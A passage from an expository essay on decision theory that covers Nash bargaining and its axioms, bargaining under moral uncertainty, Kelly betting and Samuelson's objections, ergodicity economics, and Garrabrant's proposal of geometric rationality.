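Kalai and Smorodinsky replace independence of irrelevant alternatives with monotonicity, which requires that better options for one person never leave that person with less. Nash's rule can violate this. Suppose two people can reach gains of (1, 0), (0.75, 0.75) or (0, 1), or any lottery among these. Nash's rule selects (0.75, 0.75). Now suppose (1, 0.7) is added to the options. Whatever the first person gets, the second can get at least as much as before, and usually more. But (1, 0.7) now has the highest product, so the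 second person's gain falls from 0.75 to 0.7. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, both would get about 0.77.

This is a drawback of Nash's rule, but the case for a product does not depend entirely on the disputed axiom. Treutlein favors Lensberg's axiom of multilateral stability instead. Suppose several people have reached an agreement, and some of them accept their payoffs as final while the rest bargain again over what remains. Multilateral stability requires that the second round give the same result as the first. Lensberg proved in 1988 that this axiom, together with Pareto efficiency, invariance to rescaling and equal treatment of the bargainers, leads to the Nash product. The product satisfies the axiom because, when some factors are fixed at their agreed values, the agreed values of the others still maximize the product of those that remain.

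Treutlein also cites models of the negotiation process. In a version of Ariel Rubinstein's alternating-offers game, players take turns proposing agreements, and each rejection risks ending the talks. As this risk approaches zero, the equilibrium approaches Nash's solution. This is evidence about the deals self-interested bargainers would strike, but it is weaker support for combining one person's values in the same way, since no actual bargaining takes place between them.

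### Ranking every option

Nash's rule selects one agreement, but a society or an agent may need to rank all its options. Kaneko and Nakamura (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, proposed a ranking based on the product of everyone's gains. They replace the disagreement point with an origin, an alternative that is one of the worst states for everyone. No one can fall below it, so no factor in the product is negative. They proved that the function satisfies several criteria they thought a reasonable social welfare function should meet.

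Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, proved a stronger result for positive utilities. On a ratio scale, zero is meaningful but the unit is arbitrary, as with weight. They considered complete, transitive and continuous rankings that place one option above another if it is better for everyone, and that do not change when we multiply all of one person's utilities by the same positive number. Every such ranking orders options by a weighted product of utilities, with the weights as exponents. Some exponents may be zero, unless we also require an option to rank higher whenever it is better for someone and worse for no one.

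Logarithms help to explain why. Multiplying a utility by k adds ln k to its logarithm, so the ranking must stay the same when we add a fixed amount to each person's logarithm. If two points are equally good, shifting both by the step from the first to the second produces a third point that is equally good and lies on the same line. Repeating the shift extends the line. With two people, points of equal value therefore form straight, parallel lines. They also do so under a weighted sum of logarithms, which ranks options the same way as a weighted product.

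If utilities can be negative, however, the only rankings that satisfy the conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's utility settles every comparison. Nebel (2023) gives a simpler proof in *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities*, and two people are enough to show its main idea. Rescaling can turn any pair with a positive first utility and a negative second one into any other such pair, so all these pairs must compare the same way with (0, 0). They cannot all be exactly as good as (0, 0), because some are better for both people than others, so they are either all better or all worse. If they are all better, then (0.001, −1,000,000) is better than (0, 0), and any gain to the first person, however small, outweighs any loss to the second.

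The same holds with the signs reversed, and the two kinds of mixed pair cannot both be worse than (0, 0). If they were, (0, −1) would also be worse than (0, 0). By continuity, some pair (−d, 0) close to (0, 0) would then be better than (0, −1), and some pair (0, −e) even closer to (0, 0) would be better than (−d, 0). But multiplying the second person's utilities by e turns (0, −1) into (0, −e) and leaves (−d, 0) unchanged, so (−d, 0) would have to be better than (0, −e), which is a contradiction. A parallel argument shows that the two kinds cannot both be better than (0, 0). One person's utility therefore decides how every mixed pair compares with (0, 0), and Nebel extends this to all other comparisons.

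An agent that wants to avoid comparing units can therefore use a product only if its component utilities have a floor. Nebel also notes that some writers, including Weymark, question whether a lack of comparability implies invariance to rescaling. Multiplying Jack's utilities by 100 could mean that the unit has changed or that Jack really gains a hundred times as much. The ranking should stay the same in the first case, but the axiom also forces it to stay the same in the second.

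### Bargaining between periods and moral theories

Economists and philosophers have applied bargaining theory to conflicts within a single decision maker. In *Intertemporal Choice*, a Reserve Bank of New Zealand discussion paper, Baqaee (2010) applies it to choices over time. Economists usually score a plan by a weighted arithmetic average of the utility in each period. Baqaee shows that four axioms lead to a weighted geometric average instead, for both finite and infinite time. When nothing is uncertain, a weighted sum of the logarithms of each period's utility gives the same ranking, so the same choices can also be described additively.

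*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt 2019) applies Nash's rule to people who are unsure which moral theory is true and so may be unsure, for example, whether it is permissible to eat meat. The most popular proposal for such cases is to maximize expected choiceworthiness: score each option under each theory, weight the scores by one's credence in the theories, and add them. This requires a common unit for the scores of different theories. It can also lead to fanaticism, in which a theory that the person thinks very unlikely determines the decision because the stakes are enormous under that theory.

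Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat the theories as if they were bargainers, with credences as exponents. For two theories, the agent maximizes

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the credences and d₁ and d₂ the utilities at the disagreement point. Counting one theory as two identical ones makes no difference, because x^0.2 × x^0.3 = x^0.5. The alternative of following only the theory with the highest credence fails this test, since splitting the leading theory in two could hand the decision to another.

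In one example, three options have utilities of (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) under two theories, and the disagreement point is (0, 0). The agent chooses the compromise, (0.7, 0.7), whenever its credence in the first theory is between 30 and 70 percent. With a credence of 90 percent, it would choose a lottery with a two-thirds chance of the first option and a one-third chance of the compromise. If the compromise were unavailable, it would choose the first option with 90 percent probability and the third with 10 percent. Raising the stakes under either theory would not change these probabilities. This limits fanaticism, but it also gives no extra influence to a theory on which one option would be catastrophic.

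Another difficulty is that moral theories have no obvious disagreement point, since nothing happens when they "fail to agree". Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates, including the worst available result for each theory, a lottery that chooses each theory's favorite option with probability equal to our credence in that theory, and doing nothing.

They also discuss what they call the problem of small worlds, which concerns how many decisions the theories bargain over at once. Suppose an agent has equal credence in two theories and faces two decisions. In the first decision, having its preferred option chosen is worth 10 to the first theory and 1 to the second. In the second decision, the values are reversed. If the agent applies Nash's rule to each decision separately, with a disagreement point of zero, it tosses a coin both times, and the total expected value for each theory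 is 5.5. If it applies the rule to both decisions together, it chooses each theory's preferred option in the decision where that theory has more at stake, and each theory receives 10. The second result is clearly better, but to obtain it in general, an agent would have to consider all its future decisions at once.

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. They kept that verdict in the working paper (Cotton-Barratt and Greaves 2023), though they found bargaining somewhat less prone to fanaticism. In the journal version (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt 2024), they leave open which is better. Bargaining has many of the advantages they hoped for, but so does a version of expected choiceworthiness that uses the structure of the theories' rankings to set the exchange rate between them. In the three-option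 example, adding the credence-weighted scores also selects the compromise for credences between 30 and 70 percent.

Later proposals keep the idea of internal bargaining but give credences a different role. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores dividing a person's resources among representatives of each theory in proportion to the person's credence in it, then having the representatives bargain. Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* considers a donor torn between a theory that favors global health charities and one that favors charities focused on the future. One plausible proposal is that she give 60 percent of her donations to global health. Nash's rule gives the same split if her credences are 60 and 40 percent, each theory's utility is proportional to the money its charities receive, and donating nothing counts as zero utility. But if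 the second theory's utility is the square root of the money, Nash's rule gives global health 75 percent, while dividing the money by credence still gives it 60.

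## Kelly betting and the product over time

The products in bargaining combined the utilities of different people or moral theories, but the product for a gambler who reinvests winnings involves only wealth. Each bet multiplies the wealth left by the previous one, so wealth after many bets is the starting wealth multiplied by the factors from all the bets.

### The best stake on a favorable coin

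Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and a bettor can stake any amount on heads at even odds. If the bettor stakes a fraction f of current wealth each time, heads multiplies wealth by 1 + f and tails multiplies it by 1 − f. After H heads and T tails, a starting wealth of V₀ has become

V = V₀ × (1 + f)^H × (1 − f)^T

Over a long run of tosses, the share of heads approaches 0.6 and the share of tails 0.4. The average change in log wealth per toss therefore approaches

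g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

This is the logarithm of the geometric expectation of the factor by which one toss multiplies wealth. Maximizing it is the same problem as dividing ten hours between two values with unequal exponents. The factors for a win and a loss always add up to 2, and exponents of 0.6 and 0.4 divide that total into 1.2 and 0.8. The best stake is therefore 20 percent of wealth.

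At that stake, log wealth grows on average by 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020 per toss. Typical wealth rises by about 2 percent per toss and doubles in about 34 tosses.

A bettor who wants the highest expected wealth should instead stake everything, because one toss multiplies mean wealth by 1 + 0.2f, which is largest at f = 1. After ten such bets, mean wealth is 1.2^10 ≈ 6.2 times the starting amount. The bettor ends with 1,024 times the starting amount if all ten tosses land heads, which has a probability of 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent, and with nothing otherwise.

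The gap between the mean and the typical result widens with more tosses. The results below are for 100 tosses with a starting wealth of 1.

| Stake | Growth of log wealth per toss | Mean wealth | Median wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.015 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 0.020 | 50 | 7.5 |
| 40% | −0.002 | 2,200 | 0.78 |
| 100% | Minus infinity | 83 million | 0 |

Typical wealth shrinks when the stake is above about 39 percent of wealth, even though every bet is favorable. Betting half the Kelly stake gives about three-quarters of the full stake's growth rate.

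### What Kelly and Breiman proved

John Kelly, a Bell Labs researcher interested in communication channels, imagined a gambler who gets baseball results before the bookmakers do, over a private wire that is sometimes wrong. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly 1956) showed that the gambler's highest possible growth rate at fair odds equals the rate at which the wire carries information. A wire that is right 60 percent of the time carries about 0.029 bits per game, which is the growth rate of 0.020 converted from natural logarithms to base 2.

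Kelly also proved that, with probability one, a gambler who stakes the growth-maximizing fraction will eventually get ahead of a gambler who stakes any other fixed fraction, and stay ahead. Each bet changes the logarithm of the ratio of their fortunes by a random amount. The average change favors the first gambler, and over enough bets these average gains add up to more than luck can offset.

The proof requires a game that never ends, independent bets with unchanging probabilities, and a gambler who can reinvest winnings and choose how much to stake. Kelly gave the example of a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week to bet and who cannot reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. Kelly acknowledged that if the game stopped after a set number of bets, the right stake would depend on how the gambler valued a fortune compared with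 being broke.

Kelly's proof left open whether a gambler could do better by changing the fraction over time. Breiman (1961), in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, allowed rivals to adjust their stakes based on all earlier results. He assumed independent rounds with the same odds and probabilities, a finite number of outcomes, and infinitely divisible money. If a rival's shortfalls in expected log growth add up to infinity, the ratio of the Kelly bettor's wealth to the rival's almost surely grows without limit. A rival who departs from the Kelly stake only a few times, without going broke, can keep that ratio bounded.

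Breiman's other main result is that, in the limit of large wealth targets, no strategy has a shorter expected time to reach the target than Kelly's, provided the odds meet a technical condition, as they usually do in common games. With the 60 percent coin, multiplying wealth by 100 takes about 229 tosses on average at the Kelly stake and about 306 at half that stake.

He also proved that, in the long run, the expected ratio of a rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's never exceeds its starting value. On our coin, a rival who stakes a fraction f has (1 + f)/1.2 times the Kelly bettor's wealth after heads and (1 − f)/0.8 times after tails. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, these ratios average exactly 1 for any f. A rival who stakes everything on each of ten tosses ends with nothing unless all ten are heads. The chance of that is 0.6 percent, and it would leave the rival with 1,024 times the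 starting wealth and the Kelly bettor with 6.2 times, a ratio of about 165.

A Kelly bettor's long-run advantage can take many bets to appear. On this coin, a Kelly bettor needs roughly 1,000 tosses to have a 95 percent chance of being ahead of someone who stakes half as much. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that the wait can be very long for risky investments such as business ventures, but moderate when risk is low. Over short periods, the best strategy depends on the goal. A bettor who needs to double their money on a single toss must stake everything, which works 60 percent of the time, because the Kelly stake is too small to double it.

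### Samuelson's objection

Paul Samuelson accepted that the Kelly bettor almost surely ends up richer, but denied that this makes the rule right for everyone. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971), he rejected the belief that maximizing the geometric mean at each stage will maximize, or nearly maximize, the expected utility of final wealth over a long enough sequence.

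Take a bettor whose utility is the square root of wealth. The square root of a product is the product of the square roots, so this bettor can treat each toss separately and maximize

0.6√(1 + f) + 0.4√(1 − f)

Suppose two bettors start with equal wealth and repeatedly bet at even odds on a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. The Kelly bettor stakes 20 percent of their wealth on heads each time. A bettor who wants to maximize the expected square root of wealth does best by staking about 38 percent, however many tosses remain. After 1,000 tosses, the chance that the Kelly bettor is richer is about 99.9 percent. Yet the expected square root of wealth is more than 100 times as high at the 38 percent stake, because its rare successes are enormous. With more tosses, both the Kelly bettor's chance of being richer and the other bettor's advantage in expected square root of wealth increase.

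A more cautious bettor, whose utility is −1/wealth, should stake about 10 percent. This bettor also almost surely ends up poorer than the Kelly bettor, but accepts that in exchange for smaller losses along the way. In his 1979 essay *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, Samuelson granted that the Kelly bettor would beat him "with odds that go to one", although Samuelson was acting on his own tastes for risk.

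Ross (1999) recounts that the growth theorem had led some people to suggest that any choice other than Kelly betting would be irrational. Samuelson's examples refute that claim. A bettor might want a very high chance of being richer, but an agent that maximizes expected utility also considers how much richer or poorer it might be.

Defenders of Kelly betting have largely conceded Samuelson's objections. In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, Ziemba (2016) calls them theoretically correct and replies that no utility function suits people who have a different one. He defends the Kelly rule as a practical way to pursue growth and recommends that investors who want more security put part of their money in cash.

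His own simulation illustrates the risk. Each investor started with $1,000 and made 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14 percent of the stake. Over 1,000 runs, full Kelly betting produced a median final wealth of $17,269, and 166 runs ended with more than $100,000. But 130 runs ended with $1,000 or less, and the worst ended with $18. Halving the stakes reduced the median to $8,043 and raised the worst result to $145.

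Ziemba also quotes the economist Harry Markowitz, who thought it fair to say that one portfolio does better than another in the long run if, with probability one, it eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. Markowitz added that this does not tell an investor with a finite life and upcoming expenses which portfolio to choose. David Luenberger replied by considering investors who care only about what happens in the limit of an infinite sequence. Some would maximize expected log growth, while others would trade it off against the variance of log growth. These preferences avoid Samuelson's objection only because they do not depend on wealth at any finite date.

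### Ergodicity economics

Ole Peters, a physicist at the London Mathematical Laboratory, has tried to justify the logarithm without appealing to a person's utility function. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019), he considers a fair coin that raises wealth by 50 percent on heads and lowers it by 40 percent on tails. Mean wealth rises by 5 percent per toss. But one heads and one tails multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so in the long run a single person's wealth falls by about 5 percent per toss.

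Physicists call a quantity ergodic if its average over time equals its expected value. Wealth in this gamble is not ergodic, but the change in its logarithm is. Peters argues that economists mistakenly treat averages over possible outcomes as a guide to what will happen to one person over time.

He proposes finding a function v of wealth that, given how wealth grows, would rise at a constant rate if there were no randomness. This function is wealth itself when wealth changes by fixed sums, as with a wage, and the logarithm of wealth when it changes by fixed percentages. The person should then choose the option with the fastest average growth of v. This means following the Kelly rule for percentage changes and maximizing expected wealth for fixed sums.

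Peters acknowledges that the equations match those of expected utility theory with v as the utility function. In an earlier article, *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, he had noted the equivalence with the logarithmic utility that Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738. Bernoulli took the function to describe how useful money is to a person, whereas Peters takes it to describe the person's circumstances. On his account, the same person should become more cautious when gains and losses change from fixed sums to percentages of wealth.

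Researchers in Copenhagen tested this prediction. Participants started with about $150 in each of two settings and made 312 choices in each. In the first, they chose between gambles such as winning $40 or losing $30, and in the second, between gambles such as gaining 100 percent or losing 70 percent. In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, Meder and colleagues report that risk preferences were close to linear utility in the first setting and close to logarithmic utility in the second.

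Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, reject both the theory and this reading of the experiment. They argue that expected utility theory compares probability distributions and applies even to a choice that one person makes once. It doesn't require any assumption about averages over time or any belief in parallel copies of the person.

They also give a case in which maximizing the growth rate seems to lead to the wrong choice. A person has $10,000 and faces three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 each round, leaving less than a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 each round with 99.99 percent probability and otherwise divides it by 10^200,000. B has a more than 99.9 percent chance of leaving the person with $10 million, and almost everyone would choose it. But average growth, measured in powers of ten, is −3 per round under A and about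 −19 under B, so maximizing the growth rate means choosing A.

Peters could reply that three rounds are not a long run, and that B would almost certainly ruin anyone who played tens of thousands of rounds. But that defense limits the growth rule to long sequences, and most decisions are not part of one. The example is equally a problem for anyone who applies logarithmic utility at every level of wealth. Under logarithmic utility, each further division of wealth by ten is an equal loss, even when the amount left is too small to matter.

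Doctor and colleagues point out that participants in the experiment never received the results of most rounds. The experimenters drew ten rounds at random from each setting and paid out the final amount, which they kept between zero and about $560. A proper test of expected utility would have to consider that final payment. Percentages are also harder to combine mentally than fixed sums, so participants may have been more cautious in the second setting because they were less sure where their choices would lead.

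Matthew Ford and John Kay continued the debate in *Econ Journal Watch* with *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, which describes ergodicity economics as traditional growth optimization "with a new metaphysical justification". Eleven authors replied that Ford and Kay had made two mistakes. Ford and Kay maintained their criticism in *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*.

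The program has continued to grow. The Santa Fe Institute announced a textbook by Peters and Alexander Adamou, published in June 2025, and the London Mathematical Laboratory (2026) scheduled a conference for March 2026 with sessions on financial markets, pensions and cooperation. Wheeler (2025), in *Function-Coherent Gambles with Non-Additive Sequential Dynamics*, develops the idea into a formal theory of which gambles are acceptable. He replaces the usual axiom that gambles combine by addition with an operation on logarithms that preserves the long-run growth rate.

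Peters and Oliver Hulme, one of the Copenhagen researchers, went further in May 2025. According to DRCMR, the Danish research center where Hulme works, they argue that people who maximize expected utility generally fail to maximize utility over time. For example, when the square-root bettor stakes 38 percent, the expected square root of wealth rises by about 2 percent per toss. In almost every long run, however, the actual square root of wealth grows by about 0.05 percent per toss, compared with 1 percent for the Kelly bettor. The claim is correct about a single long run, but it does not answer Samuelson, because the square-root bettor chose the larger stake to maximize average utility over all possible runs.

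### Who ends up with the money

Another argument for Kelly betting appeals to selection. If Kelly bettors almost surely outgrow everyone else, they should eventually own most of the wealth in a market.

Suppose bettors wager against each other and the track takes no cut, so the winners share the whole pool. Kelly showed that a gambler can then maximize the growth rate of their wealth by dividing all of it among the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, whatever the odds. For a coin with a 60 percent chance of heads, this means putting 60 percent of wealth on heads and 40 percent on tails. At even odds, that is equivalent to betting 20 percent on heads and keeping the rest.

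Now let Ann and Ben each have $100. Ann thinks heads has a probability of 60 percent, and Ben thinks 30 percent. Ann puts $60 on heads and Ben puts $30. If the coin lands heads, Ann receives 60/90 of the $200 pool, or about $133, and Ben receives about $67. Ann's share of the wealth has risen from 1/2 to

(½ × 0.6) / (½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.3) = 2/3

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence. Someone who gave Ann's and Ben's hypotheses equal probability before the toss would give Ann's a probability of 2/3 afterwards. In general, if bettor i has a share wᵢ of the wealth and assigned probability pᵢ to the outcome that occurred, the new share is wᵢpᵢ divided by the sum of these products over all bettors. In a related interpretation, Garrabrant views Kelly betting within a single mind as fairness between hypotheses.

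The market's odds before each toss reflect the average of the bettors' beliefs, weighted by wealth. For Ann and Ben, this average gives heads a 45 percent chance. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Nonergodicity, and Wealth Inequality* (2026), a comment on a 2023 article by Bouchaud and Farmer, notes that economists had derived this consensus belief well before that article. It also finds that Bouchaud and Farmer's program averaged each dynasty's wealth over time and then treated those averages as the dynasties' wealth at a single moment. If wealth is ergodic and has a finite mean, the averages converge to the same number, however unequal the dynasties are at any given time.

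Kelly betting does not protect a bettor whose beliefs are wrong. If the true probability of heads is 60 percent, Ann's share of the wealth approaches 100 percent and Ben's approaches zero, although both follow the Kelly rule.

In a 1992 model by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley, all investors save the same fraction of their wealth, and an investor with correct beliefs and logarithmic utility, who therefore follows the Kelly rule, comes to dominate anyone who invests differently. Correct beliefs alone are not enough to dominate. On our coin at even odds, the square-root bettor knows the true probability but achieves log growth of only 0.001 per toss, while a Kelly bettor who wrongly believes that heads has a probability of 65 percent stakes 30 percent and achieves 0.015.

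In 2006, Blume and Easley analyzed markets in which investors choose how much to save, people can insure against every contingency, and total resources stay within fixed bounds. Among equally patient investors in these markets, those with the most accurate beliefs survive, whatever their attitude to risk. This result can fail if some contingencies are uninsurable. The selection argument therefore favors logarithmic utility only under particular assumptions about saving. It also concerns who will hold the wealth, so it gives an agent a reason to bet like Kelly only if the agent wants a large share of that wealth.

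### Kelly betting and the VNM axioms

Thorp (1975), in *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion*, states the rule as maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth. When wealth is always positive, this is ordinary expected utility with a logarithmic utility function, so the rule satisfies all four VNM axioms. Kelly wrote that his reason for using the logarithm had nothing to do with how the gambler values money, but the axioms apply to the resulting preferences whatever the reason for them.

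In particular, a Kelly bettor's preferences satisfy independence. The bettor prefers a guaranteed $100 to an even chance of $50 or $150, because the gamble's geometric expectation is about $87. Mixing both options with an equal chance of some third amount halves the difference in their expected logarithms, so the bettor still prefers the mixture that includes the $100.

The restriction to positive wealth keeps the agent's preferences continuous. If wealth can be zero and the agent treats the logarithm of zero as minus infinity, no chance of total ruin is small enough to accept, so no mixture of $0 and $200 is exactly as good as $100. A Kelly bettor avoids zero wealth by never betting everything when the whole bet could be lost.

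Garrabrant, who groups Kelly betting with Nash bargaining in introducing *Geometric Rationality* (2022), also describes it as equivalent to maximizing an expected logarithm.

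## The proposal to replace arithmetic with geometric expectations

Kelly betting maximizes a geometric average of a gambler's wealth, and Nash bargaining maximizes a geometric average of several people's expected utilities. Garrabrant counts both as examples of what he calls geometric rationality, along with Thompson sampling (a method for learning which of several actions works best) and "(arguably)" Bayesian updating. He defines geometric rationality loosely, as a cluster of techniques that tend to maximize the geometric expectation of "natural features (of the world or the self)", such as an amount of money.

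| Technique | Quantity averaged geometrically | Exponents |
|---|---|---|
| Nash bargaining | Each person's expected utility | The probability of being each person, for someone who does not know who they are |
| Kelly betting | Wealth after the bet | The probability of each result |
| Thompson sampling | The probability of taking the best action | The probability of each hypothesis about which action is best |
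| Bayesian updating | The probability assigned to the true state of the world | The probability of each state before the evidence |

### Thompson sampling as a bargain

Suppose a gambler faces two slot machines and thinks there is a 70 percent chance that machine A pays better on average and a 30 percent chance that machine B does. Under Thompson sampling, the gambler picks one of these hypotheses at random, according to its probability, and plays the machine that is better under that hypothesis. On the first play, the gambler has a 70 percent chance of choosing A. Each result changes the probabilities, so over time the gambler plays the better machine more often.

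Garrabrant derives this rule by treating the hypotheses as if they were bargainers. The utility of each is the probability that the agent takes the action it favors, and its bargaining weight is its own probability. If the gambler plays A with probability p, the weighted product is

p^0.7 × (1 − p)^0.3

This is the problem of dividing a fixed budget between two values, so the best p equals the exponent, 0.7. The arithmetic average, 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), is highest when the gambler always plays A.

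The same result holds for any number of actions. Let qᵢ be the total probability of the hypotheses that favor action i, and pᵢ the probability that the agent takes it. The agent maximizes

q₁ ln p₁ + q₂ ln p₂ + … + qₖ ln pₖ

where the p's must add up to 1. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, a 2025 reconstruction of Garrabrant's ideas, solves this with Lagrange multipliers. At the best point, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so the ratio qᵢ/pᵢ must be the same for every action. Since the q's and the p's both add up to 1, that ratio is 1, and each pᵢ equals qᵢ.

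Garrabrant recommends Thompson sampling because it makes an agent explore. Suppose an agent takes seriously a hypothesis that is right about everything except its prediction that wolves will eat anyone who takes a certain safe action. An agent that maximizes expected reward one round at a time may never take that action and so never discover the mistake. Choosing at random 1 percent of the time would reveal it, but then 1 percent of choices would stay random forever. Lowering the chance of a random choice to 1/t on day t can also fail, because a hypothesis might predict wolves only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The chances of a random choice on those days add up to only 2, so the agent might never test the prediction. With Thompson sampling, the probability of taking the best action approaches 1, as long as the true hypothesis starts with a positive probability and the best action is better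 by at least some fixed margin.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to expected-reward maximizers, because an agent that planned many rounds ahead would sometimes explore to gain information. Thompson sampling also ignores the size of the stakes. If the agent thinks there is a 10 percent chance of wolves and otherwise expects the action to be best, it takes the action 90 percent of the time, however bad being eaten would be. Garrabrant likes that improbable hypotheses don't gain influence when the rewards they predict are enormous, but the same feature leaves the agent exposed to improbable disasters.

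The exploration also comes from the choice of what to multiply. Suppose each machine pays $10 on average if it is the better one and $9 if it is not. The geometric expectation of the average payout across the two hypotheses is

(9 + p)^0.7 × (10 − p)^0.3

This is highest at p = 1, so a gambler who geometrically maximizes payouts always plays A. To get Thompson sampling, the gambler has to maximize the probability of choosing the better machine instead. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* notes that Thompson sampling, Bayesian updating and its version of Kelly betting all score outcomes by some kind of representation, and calls this "kind of weird".

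### Beliefs and bets as bargains

Garrabrant models Bayesian updating as an agent choosing new probabilities for the possible states of the world. The agent maximizes the geometric expectation of the probability it assigns to the true state, using its old probabilities as exponents. If it has learned nothing, its best choice is to keep its old probabilities.

Suppose the agent gives rain a probability of 50 percent, snow 30 percent and sun 20 percent, then learns that it is not sunny. Setting the probability of sun to zero makes the product zero, whatever probabilities the agent gives rain and snow. Garrabrant therefore requires rain and snow to have a total probability of at least b, and lets b approach 1. When b is 99 percent, the product is largest when rain has a probability of about 61.9 percent and snow about 37.1 percent. In the limit, the probabilities are 62.5 and 37.5 percent, as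 Bayes' rule requires. Maximizing the arithmetic expectation instead would make the agent certain of rain.

Garrabrant admits that this is a complicated way to reach a simple formula, but he thinks it is useful because it also covers cases that ordinary conditioning does not, such as learning that two events are independent. That information is about the probabilities themselves and does not rule out any state of the world.

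His account of Kelly betting gives each possible future self a share of the gambler's money equal to its probability. With $100 and a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, the self who sees heads bets $60 and the self who sees tails bets $40. At even odds, the two bets net out to $20 on heads, which is the Kelly stake.

If a winning bet earns only 95 cents per dollar staked, betting on both sides wastes money. It leaves the gambler with $117 after heads and $78 after tails. Under a Nash bargain between the two selves, where the disagreement point is having no money, the gambler stakes about $17.90 on heads and nothing on tails. This still leaves $117 after heads, but about $82 after tails.

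Kelly's argument required a long sequence of bets, while this one applies to a single bet. But it assumes that a possible self can own part of the money. Samuelson's square-root bettor, who cares about the average over all possible selves, has no reason to accept that assumption.

### The formal definition

Garrabrant gives a formal definition in *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*. He warns that it is not good enough for general use and asks readers to apply it only within that essay. The definition starts with a probability distribution over utility functions, each with values in a bounded interval such as 0 to 1. If the agent has utility functions U₁ to Uₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it ranks each lottery L by

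(E_L[U₁])^p₁ × (E_L[U₂])^p₂ × … × (E_L[Uₙ])^pₙ

where E_L[U₁] is the ordinary expected value of U₁ under the lottery. This is the product of expected utilities, with the probabilities as exponents.

An agent that gives a single utility function a probability of 1 maximizes that function's expected value. Expected utility maximization is therefore a special case of Garrabrant's definition, which is weaker than VNM rationality. The definition also allows an agent to prefer a lottery to every one of its outcomes, which violates independence. Garrabrant gives the example of a married couple choosing where to live, and defends them for keeping to the policy that looked best at the outset.

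The definition fits Nash bargaining better than Kelly betting. If wealth is the agent's only utility function, the rule maximizes expected wealth, so the agent stakes everything on a favorable coin. The rule recovers the Kelly stake only if each future self has a separate utility function. One function equals the agent's wealth if the coin lands heads and zero otherwise, and the other does the same for tails. With exponents of 0.6 and 0.4, the product ranks stakes the way Kelly did.

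### Choosing without knowing who you are

The veil of ignorance is a thought experiment in which people choose for a group without knowing which member they will be. Garrabrant (2022) uses it in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* to compare two ways of choosing. A utilitarian behind the veil maximizes expected utility averaged over everyone they might be. An egalitarian maximizes the expected utility of whoever ends up worst off.

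The utilitarian needs a probability of being each person, the egalitarian needs a zero point for each person, and both need a common scale for people's utilities. Garrabrant thinks we have some idea of how to find the probabilities and the zero points, but not the scale. Each rule can also go badly wrong if the scale is wrong. If one person gets a huge amount of utility from every cookie, the utilitarian gives that person nearly all the resources. The egalitarian does the same for someone whom nothing can make more than slightly happy.

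Given the probabilities and zero points, there is always a scale on which the option that maximizes the weighted product of expected utilities is best under both rules. In Nash's example of Bill and Jack, that scale divides Bill's gains by 12 and Jack's by 5.

Caspar Oesterheld pointed out in a comment that Garrabrant had not shown that only this option has the property. Garrabrant found that other options can have it too if the egalitarian cares only about raising the lowest utility. Suppose three people are choosing, and the first can have everything she wants without taking anything from the other two, who must share. If we scale her utility down until it is always the lowest, the egalitarian has no reason to prefer any particular division between the other two. Many divisions then satisfy both rules on some scale.

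Requiring everyone to have the same utility removes this problem. Suppose an option gives everyone a utility of 1, and no option has a higher average utility. The average log utility of this equal option is 0. Any other option's average log utility is at most the log of its average utility, which is at most 0. The equal option therefore maximizes average log utility, so it must be the Nash agreement.

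This result gives the Nash product an attractive property, but the veil of ignorance does not establish that we should average geometrically over the people we might be. Stefánsson (2019) notes that John Harsanyi used the veil to defend utilitarianism, John Rawls to defend absolute priority for the worst off, and Lara Buchak to defend a position in between. Stefánsson adds that if people behind the veil dislike unknown probabilities, it supports a form of egalitarianism unlike any of these views. People behind the veil will choose the geometric average only if they already have the attitude to risk that corresponds to it.

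Charlie Steiner raised a more basic objection in reply to Garrabrant. Humans are physical systems without built-in utility functions, so someone has to decide how to model what they want. People make that decision differently, and the veil doesn't provide a neutral way to make it.

### Proportional shares and regrouping

Garrabrant's other main arguments are that geometric averaging gives every part of an agent or group a proportional share, and that the result is harder to manipulate by redrawing the boundaries between the parts. Under majority rule, a faction with 51 percent of the votes can take everything, so the outcome depends heavily on who belongs to which faction. He compares the problem to gerrymandering, the practice of drawing electoral districts to favor one party.

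To illustrate, he imagines betting on a coin at even odds alongside two friends. He has $100 and thinks heads has a 60 percent chance, so he stakes $20 on heads. His first friend also has $100 but thinks tails has a 90 percent chance, so she stakes $80 on tails. Together, the two of them have bet a net $60 on tails. The second friend, Marge, has $200 and thinks the other two are equally likely to be right, so she gives tails a 65 percent chance and also stakes $60 on it.

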